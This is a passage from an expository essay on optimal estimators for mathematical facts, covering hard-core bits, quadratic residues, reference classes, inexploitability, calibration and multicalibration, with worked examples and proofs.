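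Because f is one-to-one, f(x) determines x, and a reasoner with unlimited time could find x by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that if f is one-way, no efficient algorithm can guess x·y from f(x) and y noticeably better than by tossing a coin. A bit with this property is called hard-core. A single bit of x is not always hard-core, because a one-way function may reveal part of its input, for example by copying the first half of x and scrambling only the second half.

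Their proof turns a good guesser for x·y into an algorithm that finds x. Suppose first that the guesser is always right. If y has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, then x·y is the i-th bit of x, so k questions are enough to find all of x.

Now suppose the guesser is right for only 80% of the strings y. We choose y at random and let y′ be y with its i-th bit flipped. The correct answers for y and y′ differ exactly when the i-th bit of x is 1. The guesser is right about both at least 60% of the time, so we can find that bit of x by a majority vote over many random choices of y.

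This method fails if the guesser is right only 51% of the time, because one of the two guesses is wrong too often. We can avoid one of the guesses by choosing, say, 20 random strings and trying all of the roughly one million combinations of their inner products with x. One combination must be correct, and from it we can work out the inner product of x with every sum (modulo 2) of some of the 20 strings. We then know the answers for about a million strings y, so the guesser has to be right only about y′, and the majority vote works again. Each combination produces a candidate for x, and we recognise the correct one by applying f to it.

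### Why the best estimate is one half

The constant estimate 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 whether the answer is 0 or 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that it is an optimal estimator for any hard-core bit of a one-to-one function, with negligible allowed error. They show that if it were not optimal, someone could guess the bit better than by tossing a coin.

If the constant is not optimal, some efficient algorithm Q has an error of at most 1/4 − δ, where δ is at least a constant times 1/kᵈ for some fixed d and infinitely many sizes k. We can assume that the outputs of Q lie between 0 and 1. We build a guesser that runs Q, obtains an estimate q, and then guesses 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. (With coin tosses it can match these probabilities only up to a rounding error of about 2⁻ᵏ, which is negligible.)

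If the true bit is 1, the guesser is wrong with probability 1 − q, and if the true bit is 0, it is wrong with probability q. In both cases this is the distance between the estimate and the truth. The average distance is never greater than the square root of the average squared distance, so

probability of a wrong guess ≤ √(1/4 − δ) ≤ 1/2 − δ.

The last step holds because (1/2 − δ)² = 1/4 − δ + δ², which is at least 1/4 − δ. The guesser is therefore right with probability at least 1/2 + δ at infinitely many sizes, which contradicts the assumption that the bit is hard-core. For example, an estimator with an error of 0.24 would let us guess the bit correctly at least 51% of the time.

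The argument also works in the other direction. If someone can guess the bit correctly with probability 1/2 + δ, then an estimator that answers 1/2 + δ when the guess is 1 and 1/2 − δ when it is 0 has an error of 1/4 − δ². Guessing correctly 51% of the time therefore reduces the error only from 0.25 to 0.2499. But if δ is not negligible, neither is δ², so for an evenly balanced bit, the constant 1/2 is optimal exactly when the bit is hard-core.

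The theorem compares the constant with all efficient algorithms that use random bits but no advice. Kosoy and Appel also state a version for algorithms with advice of polynomial length, which requires f to be hard to invert even for them. The constant estimator uses neither random bits nor advice. Its optimality depends on the unproved assumption that f is hard to invert. If f could be inverted efficiently, the optimal estimate would be the true value.

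### The relation to pseudorandomness

Kosoy and Appel describe their concept as complementary to pseudorandomness. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient algorithm that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Hard-core bits are one way to build such a generator. If f also permutes the k-bit strings, we can start with a random x, apply f repeatedly, and output one hard-core bit at each step.

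The designer of a pseudorandom generator looks for a deterministic process whose output has a chosen appearance, usually that of a fair coin. With an optimal estimator, we start from a given deterministic process and calculate what its output looks like to someone with limited time. If the output is always 0 or 1, its apparent average is also the apparent probability of a 1. If the output f(x) can take more values, we can also estimate f(x)², and the two estimates together give an apparent variance.

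Both theories cover a hard-core bit, since it looks like a fair coin and its optimal estimate is 1/2. Most questions that interest us are less symmetric, and efficient algorithms can find out something about them but can't answer them completely.

### A quadratic residue

An example of this kind, not in Kosoy and Appel's paper, follows from a standard assumption in cryptography. Let N = pq be the product of two different large random primes, and choose x at random from the numbers below N that share no prime factor with N. The question is the pair (N, x). The answer is 1 if x is a quadratic residue modulo N, meaning that some square z² leaves remainder x when divided by N, and 0 otherwise.

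A number is a quadratic residue modulo N exactly when it is one modulo p and also modulo q. For each of the two primes, half of the possible remainders other than 0 are squares. The numbers x therefore fall into four equally large groups, and only one group, a quarter of the total, consists of quadratic residues modulo N. With N = 21 = 3 × 7 there are twelve possible values of x:

| | Square modulo 7 | Not a square modulo 7 |
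|---|---|---|
| **Square modulo 3** | 1, 4, 16 | 10, 13, 19 |
| **Not a square modulo 3** | 2, 8, 11 | 5, 17, 20 |

Of the 12 positive integers below 21 that are coprime to it, only 1, 4 and 16 are quadratic residues modulo 21. A reasoner who knows only this proportion would answer 1/4 every time, with a mean squared error of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

He can improve on this with the Jacobi symbol, which is +1 if x is a square modulo both primes or neither, and −1 if it is a square modulo just one. For N = 21, the symbol is +1 for the numbers in the top left and bottom right cells of the table and −1 for the other six.

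We can compute the symbol efficiently without knowing p and q. We can swap two odd numbers with no common factor, and the sign changes only if both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. For example, the symbol of 5 with respect to 21 equals the symbol of 21 with respect to 5. Since 21 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5, and 1 is always a square, the symbol is +1. For larger numbers, we keep swapping and taking remainders, with a separate rule for factors of 2, and the numbers shrink quickly.

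If the Jacobi symbol is −1, x cannot be a quadratic residue modulo N, so the correct answer is 0. If it is +1, x is equally likely to be a quadratic residue or not. This suggests an estimator that answers 0 when the symbol is −1 and 1/2 when it is +1. Its squared error is 0 for the half of the numbers with symbol −1 and 1/4 for the half with symbol +1, so it averages 1/8. For N = 21, six of the twelve numbers contribute 1/4 each, so the average is (6 × 1/4)/12 = 1/8.

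This estimator is optimal under the quadratic residuosity assumption, according to which no efficient algorithm can distinguish the quadratic residues from the other numbers with symbol +1 noticeably better than by chance. Suppose some efficient algorithm had an overall error of at most 1/8 − δ, where δ is not negligible. Our estimator already has an error of 0 on the numbers with symbol −1, so the algorithm can only do better on those with symbol +1. These are exactly half of the total, so its error on them must be at most 1/4 − 2δ. The construction from the proof for hard-core bits then turns the algorithm into a guesser that is right about these numbers with a probability of at least 1/2 + 2δ, which contradicts the assumption.

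Like the walker's divisions by 2, 3 and 5, computing the Jacobi symbol rules out some numbers and raises the probability for the rest, here from 1/4 to 1/2. The walker can keep improving his estimate by dividing by more primes, but under the assumption, no further efficient calculation helps with a number whose symbol is +1. The constant estimate 1/4 has an error 1/16 larger at every size than the estimate that uses the symbol, so it is not optimal for any class of allowed errors that must vanish.

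This assumption is stronger than the assumption that factoring is hard. Anyone who can factor N can check in polynomial time whether x is a square modulo p and modulo q, but there might also be a way to recognise quadratic residues without factoring. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali based an encryption scheme on the assumption in 1982. The sender encrypts a 0 as a random quadratic residue and a 1 as a random non-residue with symbol +1. If both bits are equally likely, an eavesdropper's best efficient estimate is 1/2, while the recipient, who chose p and q, can calculate the bit exactly.

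## What the estimate says about a single fact

An optimal estimator returns a number for each question, but its optimality is defined only by its average error over all questions of a given size. It is therefore not obvious that we can call its number for a single question "the probability of this fact".

### Where the question came from

The estimate depends on the distribution that the questions come from. For a hard-core bit, the optimal estimate is 1/2 if someone draws the hidden string at random. If they then randomly discard two thirds of the questions whose bit is 0, the bit is 1 in three quarters of the remaining questions, so the constant estimate 3/4 becomes optimal. Each remaining question has the same string and the same answer as before, but its estimate has changed from 1/2 to 3/4.

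Philosophers call a similar difficulty the reference class problem. To estimate the probability that Alice will die within a year, a life insurer has to look up the death rate in some group of people like her. She belongs to many such groups, and their death rates differ. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty affects other accounts of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency.

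In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) illustrate the problem with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts in the crowd paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we class him with the whole crowd, 10% if we class him with the scouts and 33% if we class him with the Canadians.

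With these numbers, counting settles whether Alfred paid. If he had not, the nine scouts and the two Canadians who did would be eleven different people, but only ten people paid. So Alfred paid, and there is no need to choose between the three percentages. If 20 people had paid instead of 10, the counting argument would fail, and the problem of which percentage to use would remain.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1977 to use only reference classes that are "objectively homogeneous", meaning that no way of subdividing the class changes the probability. For mathematical facts, this requirement brings back the classical answer of 0 or 1, because we can always divide a class of numbers into primes and composites, so a class is homogeneous only if all its members have the same answer. Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can check the requirement with finite data and computation,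 and they consider only classes that a limited amount of both can identify. The theory of optimal estimators imposes a similar restriction, since a competing algorithm can treat a class of questions differently only if it can recognise that class efficiently.

### Changing the weights

Under this restriction, an optimal estimator depends less on the distribution than you would expect from the definition. Kosoy and Appel form a new distribution by multiplying each question's probability by a weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The weights must be nonnegative, bounded and efficiently computable. If P is optimal for the old distribution with an allowed error of ε, and the average weight under that distribution is α, then, given enough advice, P is also optimal for the new distribution with an allowed error proportional to ε/α.

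For example, suppose we have to estimate the probability that a random number x is a quadratic residue, and we give weight 1 to numbers with Jacobi symbol +1 and weight 0 to the others. This weighting raises the share of quadratic residues from 1/4 to 1/2. The estimator that uses the symbol already gives 1/2 for these numbers, so it needs no correction. Because the average weight is 1/2, the allowed error doubles.

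The proof is simplest for weights of this kind, which only keep or discard questions. Let Q be any other efficient algorithm. We build a third algorithm that computes a question's weight, then answers as Q does if the weight is 1 and as P does if it is 0. Since P is optimal, the third algorithm's average error is at most ε smaller than P's. It differs from P only on the questions we keep, so any advantage comes from those questions. If they make up a share α of all questions, Q's average error on them is at most ε/α smaller than P's.

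For general weights, Kosoy and Appel repeat this step with a threshold t. The algorithm Qₜ answers as Q does if the weight is at least t, and otherwise as P does. Comparing Qₜ with P gives

E[1(W ≥ t) × ((P − f)² − (Q − f)²)] ≤ ε,

where 1(W ≥ t) is 1 if the weight is at least t and 0 if it is smaller. We now integrate both sides over all thresholds from 0 to the largest weight M. A question with weight w counts only for the thresholds up to w, so the integral multiplies its contribution by w. The result is

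E[W × ((P − f)² − (Q − f)²)] ≤ Mε.

Dividing by α turns the left-hand side into an average over the new distribution.

The argument needs a single ε for all thresholds, and the proof uses advice to get one. The threshold that gives Q its largest advantage may differ at each size, so the algorithm that combines all the Qₜ receives that threshold as advice, rounded to within a small distance ζ. The rounding adds an error proportional to ζ, so ζ must be an allowed error, and the advice needs about log₂(1/ζ) bits. If errors of up to a constant times 1/(k + 1) are allowed, advice of logarithmic length is enough. Negligible errors need longer advice, because rounding to c × log₂ k bits leaves an error of about 1/kᶜ. About (log₂ k)² bits would be enough. If the weight takes only a few fixed values, the proof needs only a few thresholds and no advice.

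### Selections that require the answer

The theorem covers selection by features that an efficient algorithm can detect in the question, but its guarantee can fail when questions are selected by their answers. For example, suppose a one-way function is hard to invert even with polynomial advice. The constant 1/2 is then an optimal estimate of its hard-core bit among algorithms with enough advice for the theorem. Selecting only the questions whose bit is 1 keeps half of them, so the allowed error would only double if the theorem applied. On these questions, however, the constant 1 has an error of 0, while the constant 1/2 has an error of 1/4. The theorem doesn't apply because the weight used for the selection is the hard-core bit itself, which no efficient algorithm can compute from the question.

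Such questions are still easy to produce. The person setting them can choose x and y at random, compute the bit, and start again if it is 0. If the bit is 1, they announce f(x) and y. This takes two attempts on average. An estimate of 1/2 is therefore a fair price for a bet only if the other party does not know x.

The guarantee also weakens as the selection narrows. If we keep one question in a thousand, the allowed error becomes a thousand times larger. If we keep a share of 1/k³, a negligible error remains negligible, but an error of 1/(k + 1) grows beyond 1, the largest squared error an estimate between 0 and 1 can have. If we keep only one of the 9 × 10ᵏ⁻¹ numbers with k digits, even a negligible error can grow beyond 1, and the theorem then gives no information about the estimate for that number.

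Roth and Tolbert find that statistical prediction has the same contrast between many cases and a single case. If two models make clearly different predictions about many people, those people form a reference class of their own, and data about them will show that at least one of the models is wrong. This test can't be run on a single person, and Roth and Tolbert concede that the reference class problem remains in that case.

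### A single number

Even with an agreed distribution, the definition does not fix the estimate for any particular number. Suppose we change an exact primality test so that it returns 0.9 for 7614829. This changes its average error at only one size, so the program is still an optimal estimator. We could do the same for any finite list of numbers. If each k-digit number is equally likely, we could even make the answer wrong for one number of every size, because this adds at most 1/(9 × 10ᵏ⁻¹) to the average error, which is negligible.

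A finite version of the theory would have to replace the asymptotic terms with numbers. It would fix one distribution, a maximum number of steps and a tolerance such as 0.001. It would also have to fix a programming language, because the number of steps depends on it, and a maximum program length, because a program could otherwise contain a table of all the answers. For example, a table showing which of the nine million seven-digit numbers are prime takes only about 1.1 megabytes, at one bit per number. An estimator within these limits would count as optimal if no other program within them had an average squared error lower by more than 0.001.

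With a fixed limit of a million steps, the theorems would have to account for running time exactly. In the proof about weights, the combined algorithm computes the weight and then runs P or Q, so the proof would cover only those weights and competitors for which the whole calculation stays within the limit.

Trial division illustrates what such a theory could provide. Suppose the permitted programs may test a number for divisibility by three fixed primes and must then give an estimate. For numbers near 7614829, testing 2, 3 and 5 gives the lowest average squared error, 0.048, and produces the walker's estimate of 24%. A program that tests 2, 3 and 271 correctly answers 0 for 7614829, but its average squared error is higher, at 0.051. The best estimate under this finite standard is therefore 24%, but only because we allowed three divisions.

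Mathematics doesn't determine which limits to choose, so a finite theory would give definite values only relative to a convention. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, also combines probability with the theory of algorithms to define fair bets on unproven statements. He relates his model to the "semi-rigorous proofs" of the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, which would make a theorem almost certain instead of certain. He remarks that such proofs would be inherently subjective.

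### Odd perfect numbers and the continuum hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel see a strong intuitive case for giving the statement about the number plate a probability, but they doubt that two other statements have meaningful ones. The first is "there are no odd perfect numbers". A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and when they wrote, nobody knew whether an odd one exists. The second is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

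Their reasons concern how a bet could be settled. We can test 7614829 directly, and we know in advance the longest this could take. A search for odd perfect numbers has no such limit. It might take extremely long to find one, and it can never confirm that none exists. A proof would help, but nobody can know beforehand whether one exists or how long finding it will take. Even with a proof, the loser could ask whether its axioms are consistent, since inconsistent axioms prove everything. Kosoy and Appel think it arguable that we know only from experience that such axioms are consistent, and so can't be completely certain of it.

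The continuum hypothesis is harder still, because no calculation could directly confirm either it or its negation. Neither follows from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, if those axioms are consistent.

These are good reasons not to bet, but they don't show that the definition excludes such statements. The definition requires only that each question has an answer, even if nobody can find it. *Optimal predictor schemes* suggests applying the theory to the set of true sentences of a formal logic. We could take random sentences about whole numbers and let f be 1 for the true ones and 0 for the false ones. Kosoy and Appel prove that every problem, including this one, has an optimal estimator with advice in the two-parameter form of the theory, but they warn that the advice may be uncomputable. Nobody could measure the estimator's average error either, because no program can decide which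 of the sentences are true. To include the continuum hypothesis, we would also have to assume that it is either true or false, which some philosophers and set theorists dispute. Theories such as that of Garrabrant and colleagues have a wider scope here because they assign probabilities to all sentences of a formal language.

### Questions about bounded proofs

A calculation can settle some questions of logic if we limit the length of proofs. For a formal system such as ZFC, we can ask whether a given sentence has a proof of at most n symbols. If the system uses 100 symbols, there are 100ⁿ strings of length n, and a program can check all of these and the shorter ones. This takes far too long in practice, but we know in advance when it will end. Checking a single proof is fast, so the problem is in NP if n grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the sentence. Settling the bet no longer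 depends on whether the axioms are consistent, because a string either follows the rules for proofs or does not.

But the estimate now concerns whether a sentence is provable within the limit, not whether it is true. Either a sentence or its negation is true, but both may lack a short proof, so an estimator can reasonably give each a low probability. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it proves neither the continuum hypothesis nor its negation, so the correct answer for both is "no" at every n.

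A valid inference can also lead to a conclusion whose proof exceeds the limit, even when the proofs of its premises don't. Suppose that n is 1,000, and that A and "if A, then B" each have a proof of 900 symbols. Combining these proofs gives a proof of B with more than 1,800 symbols. If B has no shorter proof, a perfect estimator would assign 1 to both premises and 0 to B.

Raising the limit doesn't remove the difference. If a program could calculate, for each sentence, an n at least as large as the length of its shortest proof (if it has one), it could decide whether the sentence is provable by checking every proof up to that length. No program can decide this for every sentence in a system like ZFC if the system is consistent, so any computable rule for choosing n makes it too small for some provable sentences.

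The estimates also depend on which sentences we expect to meet. An estimator that is optimal for random sentences of logic may do badly on a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for centuries, because such a conjecture has little in common with a random sentence. The theorem about weights would help only if an efficient algorithm could recognise the sentences that mathematicians choose to study and these were not too rare among the random ones.

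## Calibration and resistance to efficient tests

An optimal estimator can give an arbitrary answer to a single question, but its errors over many questions cannot follow a pattern that an efficient algorithm can detect. If an efficient algorithm could predict when the estimates are too high or too low, it could correct them, and the estimator would not have been optimal. Kosoy and Appel use this property as a second definition of optimality, nearly equivalent to the first. They also prove that optimal estimators are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements they give a probability near 70% are true.

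### The nearest efficient function

The second definition comes from geometry. A function on the whole numbers from 1 to 12 can be treated as a point in 12-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each number. The squared distance between two functions is the average of their squared difference. In the finite model from the definition of optimality, the reasoner may use only functions of the parity of x. Each has one value for odd numbers and one for even numbers, so together they form a plane. The function f, which is 1 for primes and 0 for other numbers, lies outside this plane, and the best estimate is the point of the plane nearest to f.

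The shortest line from a point to a plane meets the plane at a right angle. Two functions are at right angles, or orthogonal, if the average of their product is zero. The errors of the best estimate should therefore average to zero after we multiply them by any function of the parity. Among the odd numbers, the estimate 2/3 is too low by 1/3 for the four primes and too high by 2/3 for 1 and 9. Among the even numbers, the estimate 1/6 is too low by 5/6 for the number 2 and too high by 1/6 for the other five. The errors in each group add up to zero, and they still do after we multiply them by a function of the parity, because that function has the same value throughout the group.

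Kosoy and Appel use this picture only as an analogy for efficient algorithms, to suggest what to prove, and their proofs do not depend on it. The sum of two efficient algorithms is efficient, just as the sum of two points in a plane through the origin is in that plane. But an algorithm that tosses coins is not a single function, and there may be no efficient algorithm nearest to f.

### A game against an efficient test

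The definition describes a game between an estimator P and a test S. The test receives the question and P's estimate, and tries to predict the direction of the error. It outputs a positive number if it predicts that the estimate is too high and a negative number if it predicts that the estimate is too low. A larger number gives the prediction more weight, and 0 means that the test abstains. P is inexploitable if for every efficient test S with bounded output there is an allowed error ε such that, for every size k,

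|E[(P(k, x) − f(x)) × S(k, x, P(k, x))]| ≤ ε(k).

The average is over the questions and over the coin tosses of both algorithms. The test has the same resource bound as the estimator's competitors.

We can also read the inequality as a statement about bets. Suppose the estimator's output P is the price of a ticket that pays f(x) dollars, and the test's output is the number of tickets a bettor sells, with a negative number meaning that the bettor buys. The profit on each ticket sold is P − f, so the expression between the bars is the bettor's average profit. Unlike the bookmaker in the classical betting argument, this bettor has to use an efficient strategy. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues satisfy a related condition that limits the profits of efficient traders.

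For example, a test can exploit the constant estimate 1/4 for quadratic residues by computing the Jacobi symbol. If the symbol is −1, the test sells a ticket for 25 cents, and the ticket never pays. If the symbol is +1, it buys a ticket for 25 cents that is worth 50 cents on average. Either way, its average gain is 25 cents per question. This test makes no profit against the estimator that outputs 0 for symbol −1 and 1/2 for symbol +1, and under the quadratic residuosity assumption no other efficient test makes more than a negligible profit.

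If P tosses no coins, the test can compute the estimate by running P itself. If P does toss coins, a second run might give a different estimate, so the test receives the original one, but not the coin tosses that produced it. Kosoy and Appel note that optimal estimators would also resist tests that received the coin tosses, but they seem to need the weaker condition for their theorem about independent facts.

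### Inexploitable estimators are optimal

Let Q be any efficient competitor of an inexploitable estimator P. We can assume that Q's outputs are bounded, because cutting off extreme outputs only reduces its error. Writing Q − f as (Q − P) + (P − f) and expanding the square gives

E[(Q − f)²] = E[(Q − P)²] + 2E[(Q − P)(P − f)] + E[(P − f)²].

For orthogonal vectors the middle term would be zero, and this would be Pythagoras' theorem. Here it is only close to zero. The difference P − Q is an efficient test, since an algorithm that receives the question and P's estimate can run Q on the question and subtract. P is inexploitable, so the middle term is at least −2ε. The first term on the right is never negative. Dropping it and rearranging gives

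E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + 2ε,

which is the condition for P to be optimal. The proof uses no advice, and the error only doubles.

### Optimal estimators are inexploitable, at a price

For the converse, suppose P is optimal and S is an efficient test whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Let c be the average of (P − f) × S, and suppose that c is positive, so that P tends to be too high where S is positive. We can correct P by subtracting a small multiple of the test's output. The corrected estimator Q = P − tS has the squared error

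E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2tc + t²E[S²].

The middle term is the gain from the correction, and the last term, which is at most t², is the cost of sometimes moving the estimate the wrong way. Since P is optimal, Q's error is at most ε smaller than P's. It follows that 2tc − t² ≤ ε, or

c ≤ t/2 + ε/(2t).

Increasing t raises the first term and lowers the second. With ε = 0.0001, both t = 0.1 and t = 0.001 give a bound of about 0.05, while the best choice, t = √ε = 0.01, gives c ≤ 0.01. In general the bound is c ≤ √ε, so an estimator that is optimal up to ε is inexploitable up to √ε.

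We cannot avoid the square root. For a hard-core bit, the optimal estimate is 1/2, with a squared error of 0.25. An estimator that always answers 0.51 has a squared error of 0.2501, only 0.0001 more. But under a test that always outputs 1, its estimates are too high by 0.01 on average, which is the square root of 0.0001.

The best t depends on ε, and ε may depend on the competitor and hence on t. Kosoy and Appel avoid this circularity with their earlier result that a single ε is enough for a whole family of competitors with common resource limits. The corrected estimator also needs advice at each size, giving t and whether to add or subtract. If t is a power of 2, the advice need only contain the exponent for t, so advice of logarithmic length is always enough. When errors of order 1/(k + 1) are allowed, t never needs to be much smaller than 1/√(k + 1). At k = 1,000,000 this is about 2⁻¹⁰,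 so four bits for the exponent and one for the sign are enough.

For these errors we don't need advice. An ordinary program can compute t = 1/√(k + 1), and we can treat adding and subtracting as two separate competitors, one of which gives the bound at each size. For negligible errors we use t = 1/kᵈ for each fixed d in turn. Then, for every d, c is below 1/kᵈ for all large k, so c is negligible. The general theorem also covers classes of allowed errors for which no formula gives a suitable t.

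### Calibration

Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability that each of 100 people is married, and gives 60 of them a probability between 70% and 80%. Kosoy and Appel explain that if the forecaster is well calibrated, roughly 42 to 48 of those 60 people should be married. Similarly, if we take all questions of size k for which an optimal estimator gives estimates between a and b, their average true answer should also lie between a and b, up to a small margin.

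To find the margin, let α be the share of questions whose estimates lie between a and b, and let d be the average of P − f over these questions. A competitor can run P and subtract d whenever the estimate lies between a and b. This lowers the average squared error by d² on these questions and by αd² overall. Since P is optimal, αd² ≤ ε, so d is at most √(ε/α) in either direction. The average estimate on these questions lies between a and b, so the average of f lies between a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α).

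The competitor needs d as advice, and in Kosoy and Appel's proof it receives an approximation, a number between d/2 and d that is short to write down. The correction then achieves at least three quarters of the possible gain, and the margin grows by a factor of at most √(4/3), or about 1.15. Kosoy and Appel derive this theorem from the one about reweighting questions, and it requires the same amount of advice.

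A test that outputs 1 for the questions in the group and 0 for all others gives a weaker result. The bound c ≤ √ε then means that αd ≤ √ε, so the margin is √ε/α. For ε = 0.0001 the two margins compare as follows:

| Share of questions in the group | Margin √(ε/α) | Margin √ε/α |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 |

For a group with 1% of the questions, the second margin is useless because it is at least 1, and the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than that. The first margin is 0.1, so if the estimates in such a group lie between 0.7 and 0.8, the true frequency lies between 0.6 and 0.9. For a group with 0.01% of the questions, neither margin rules out any frequency. Similarly, one wouldn't expect a forecaster's record on three or four cases to match his stated probabilities.

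The theorem covers any group that an efficient algorithm can recognise, even if membership depends on more than the estimate. One such group is the numbers that end in a 7 and have an estimate between 20% and 30%. More generally, the theorem covers bounded, non-negative weights. If α is the average weight and δ is the average of the weight times P − f, then δ²/α is an allowed error.

This is a much stronger requirement than ordinary calibration. In the number-plate example, someone who gives every nearby number a 6.3% probability of being prime is calibrated. So is someone who rules out multiples of 2, 3 and 5 and gives the remaining numbers 24%, and so is a perfect primality test. We can't tell from calibration which of these estimators is the most accurate, because calibration corresponds to tests that receive only the estimate and not the question.

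*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar pair of theorems for tests of this kind. The theorems concern adjustments made to a predictor's output afterwards that treat similar predictions similarly. If no such adjustment reduces the loss much, the predictor is nearly calibrated, in a sense that tolerates small changes in the predictions. The converse also holds. The paper suggests that this may explain why large neural networks are often calibrated although nobody trained them for it.

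### Multicalibration

Computer scientists who study fairness arrived at nearly the same definition from a practical problem. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) describe a lender who predicts whether people will repay a mortgage. Members of one community are unlikely to repay on average, and the lender assigns every member the community's average probability. These predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but they harm the members who would qualify on their own merits. Similarly, the estimator that always answers 1/4 is calibrated over all the numbers but wrong by 1/4 on average for each value of the Jacobi symbol.

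Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration within every group that a specified class of computations can identify, which they call multicalibration. A weaker requirement, now known as multiaccuracy, is that the predictions be right on average in each group. The groups may overlap and need not relate to race, sex or other protected characteristics.

They use an invented forecast to show why it matters that the groups are restricted to ones someone could have identified beforehand. A forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in city A and a 20% chance for each of ten days in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the forecast was unfair to her city's sunny days, which were as sunny as those in B. But nobody could have picked out the sunny days in advance. The questions whose hard-core bit is 1 are like the sunny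 days, because no efficient algorithm can pick them out.

In a later version of the definition, a predictor P is multicalibrated if

|E[c(x, P(x)) × (y − P(x))]| ≤ γ

for every test c in the chosen class, where y is the outcome. Apart from the sign of the error, this is Kosoy and Appel's inequality, with the class of all efficient tests and an error that depends on the size of the question. An inexploitable estimator is therefore a predictor that is multicalibrated with respect to every efficient test. If c receives only x, the inequality defines multiaccuracy. For an estimator that tosses no coins, the two requirements coincide when every efficient algorithm is in the class of tests, because a test can compute the estimate itself. They come apart when the predictor is too large for the tests to run.

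Some recent work uses calibrated multiaccuracy, a requirement between multiaccuracy and multicalibration that adds ordinary calibration to multiaccuracy. According to *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025), it is only slightly harder to achieve than multiaccuracy and can replace multicalibration in several applications. It would also be enough for the proof that inexploitable estimators are optimal. The only test in that proof is P − Q, where P is the estimate and Q depends only on the question, so we can use calibration to bound the P term and multiaccuracy to bound the Q term.

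### Real answers and invented ones

Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues restated these requirements in terms of forged data in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). Someone draws a question x and attaches either the true answer or a forged one, made by tossing a coin that shows 1 with the predicted probability P(x). A distinguisher receives the question and the answer, and outputs 1 or 0. The predictor P passes if every distinguisher in a given class outputs 1 almost equally often for true and forged answers.

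A short calculation shows how this relates to the betting game. If the attached answer is 1 with probability q, the distinguisher outputs 1 with probability

A(x, 0) + q × (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)).

Here q is f(x) for the true answer to a yes-or-no question and P(x) for the invented one. The two probabilities differ by (f(x) − P(x)) × (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)). So the distinguisher succeeds exactly to the extent that A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), used as a test, predicts P's errors. Passing is equivalent to multiaccuracy if the distinguisher receives only the question and the answer, and to multicalibration if it also receives the estimate P(x). Dwork and her colleagues define two further levels, one in which the distinguisher may query the predictor on other questions and one in which it may read the predictor's program.

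This gives the probability of a settled fact a concrete meaning. We start with a long list of random pairs (N, x), each correctly marked "square" or "not a square". In a second list, we mark every x with symbol −1 "not a square" and toss a fair coin to mark each of the others. Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell which list an entry came from noticeably better than by chance. To an efficient observer, the true answers look like coin tosses with the estimated probabilities. *Outcome Indistinguishability* draws a similar conclusion about science. If no efficient test can distinguish a predictor's simulated outcomes from real ones, even a sceptic who thinks nature is too complex for any simple model can't refute its predictions by observation.

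The requirement that true and invented answers look alike was already familiar in complexity theory. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved that every function, however complex, has a simple imitation that a given class of tests cannot distinguish from it. These imitations are the multiaccurate predictors. The result is called a regularity lemma, after Endre Szemerédi's theorem that we can divide any large and dense network into a small number of parts so that the links between most pairs of parts look random.

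Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) also used this link to carry results from the study of fairness back to complexity theory. In *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, they replaced the regularity lemma with multicalibration and obtained stronger versions of several of that lemma's consequences. One of these is the hardcore lemma: if every efficient algorithm gets at least some fixed fraction of a problem's questions wrong, then the problem contains a sizeable set of questions on which no efficient algorithm does much better than a coin toss. For the quadratic residues, the best efficient yes-or-no answers are wrong for about a quarter of the numbers, and the numbers with symbol +1 form such a set.

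In that example, the Jacobi symbol divides the questions into two groups, and within each group only the average answer is useful to an efficient observer. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) contains a general result of this form. For answers of a fixed length, it uses an efficient algorithm to sort the questions into a limited number of groups and replaces each answer with a random draw from the answers in its group. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, find such groups in another problem. They show that the properties of an unknown yes-or-no function that an efficient algorithm can check from a few random examples are, approximately, those that depend only on the function's averages over a few efficiently recognisable groups of inputs.

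### The size of the predictor

The main difference from Kosoy and Appel's theory is the predictor's resources. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider groups that each contain at least a fraction γ of the population and can be identified by circuits with s gates. They construct a predictor that is calibrated in every group up to an error α, with size at most a constant times s/(α⁴γ). They call this "only slightly larger" than the circuits for the groups, because the factor does not depend on how complex the truth is. But with α = γ = 0.1, the factor is 100,000 times the constant.

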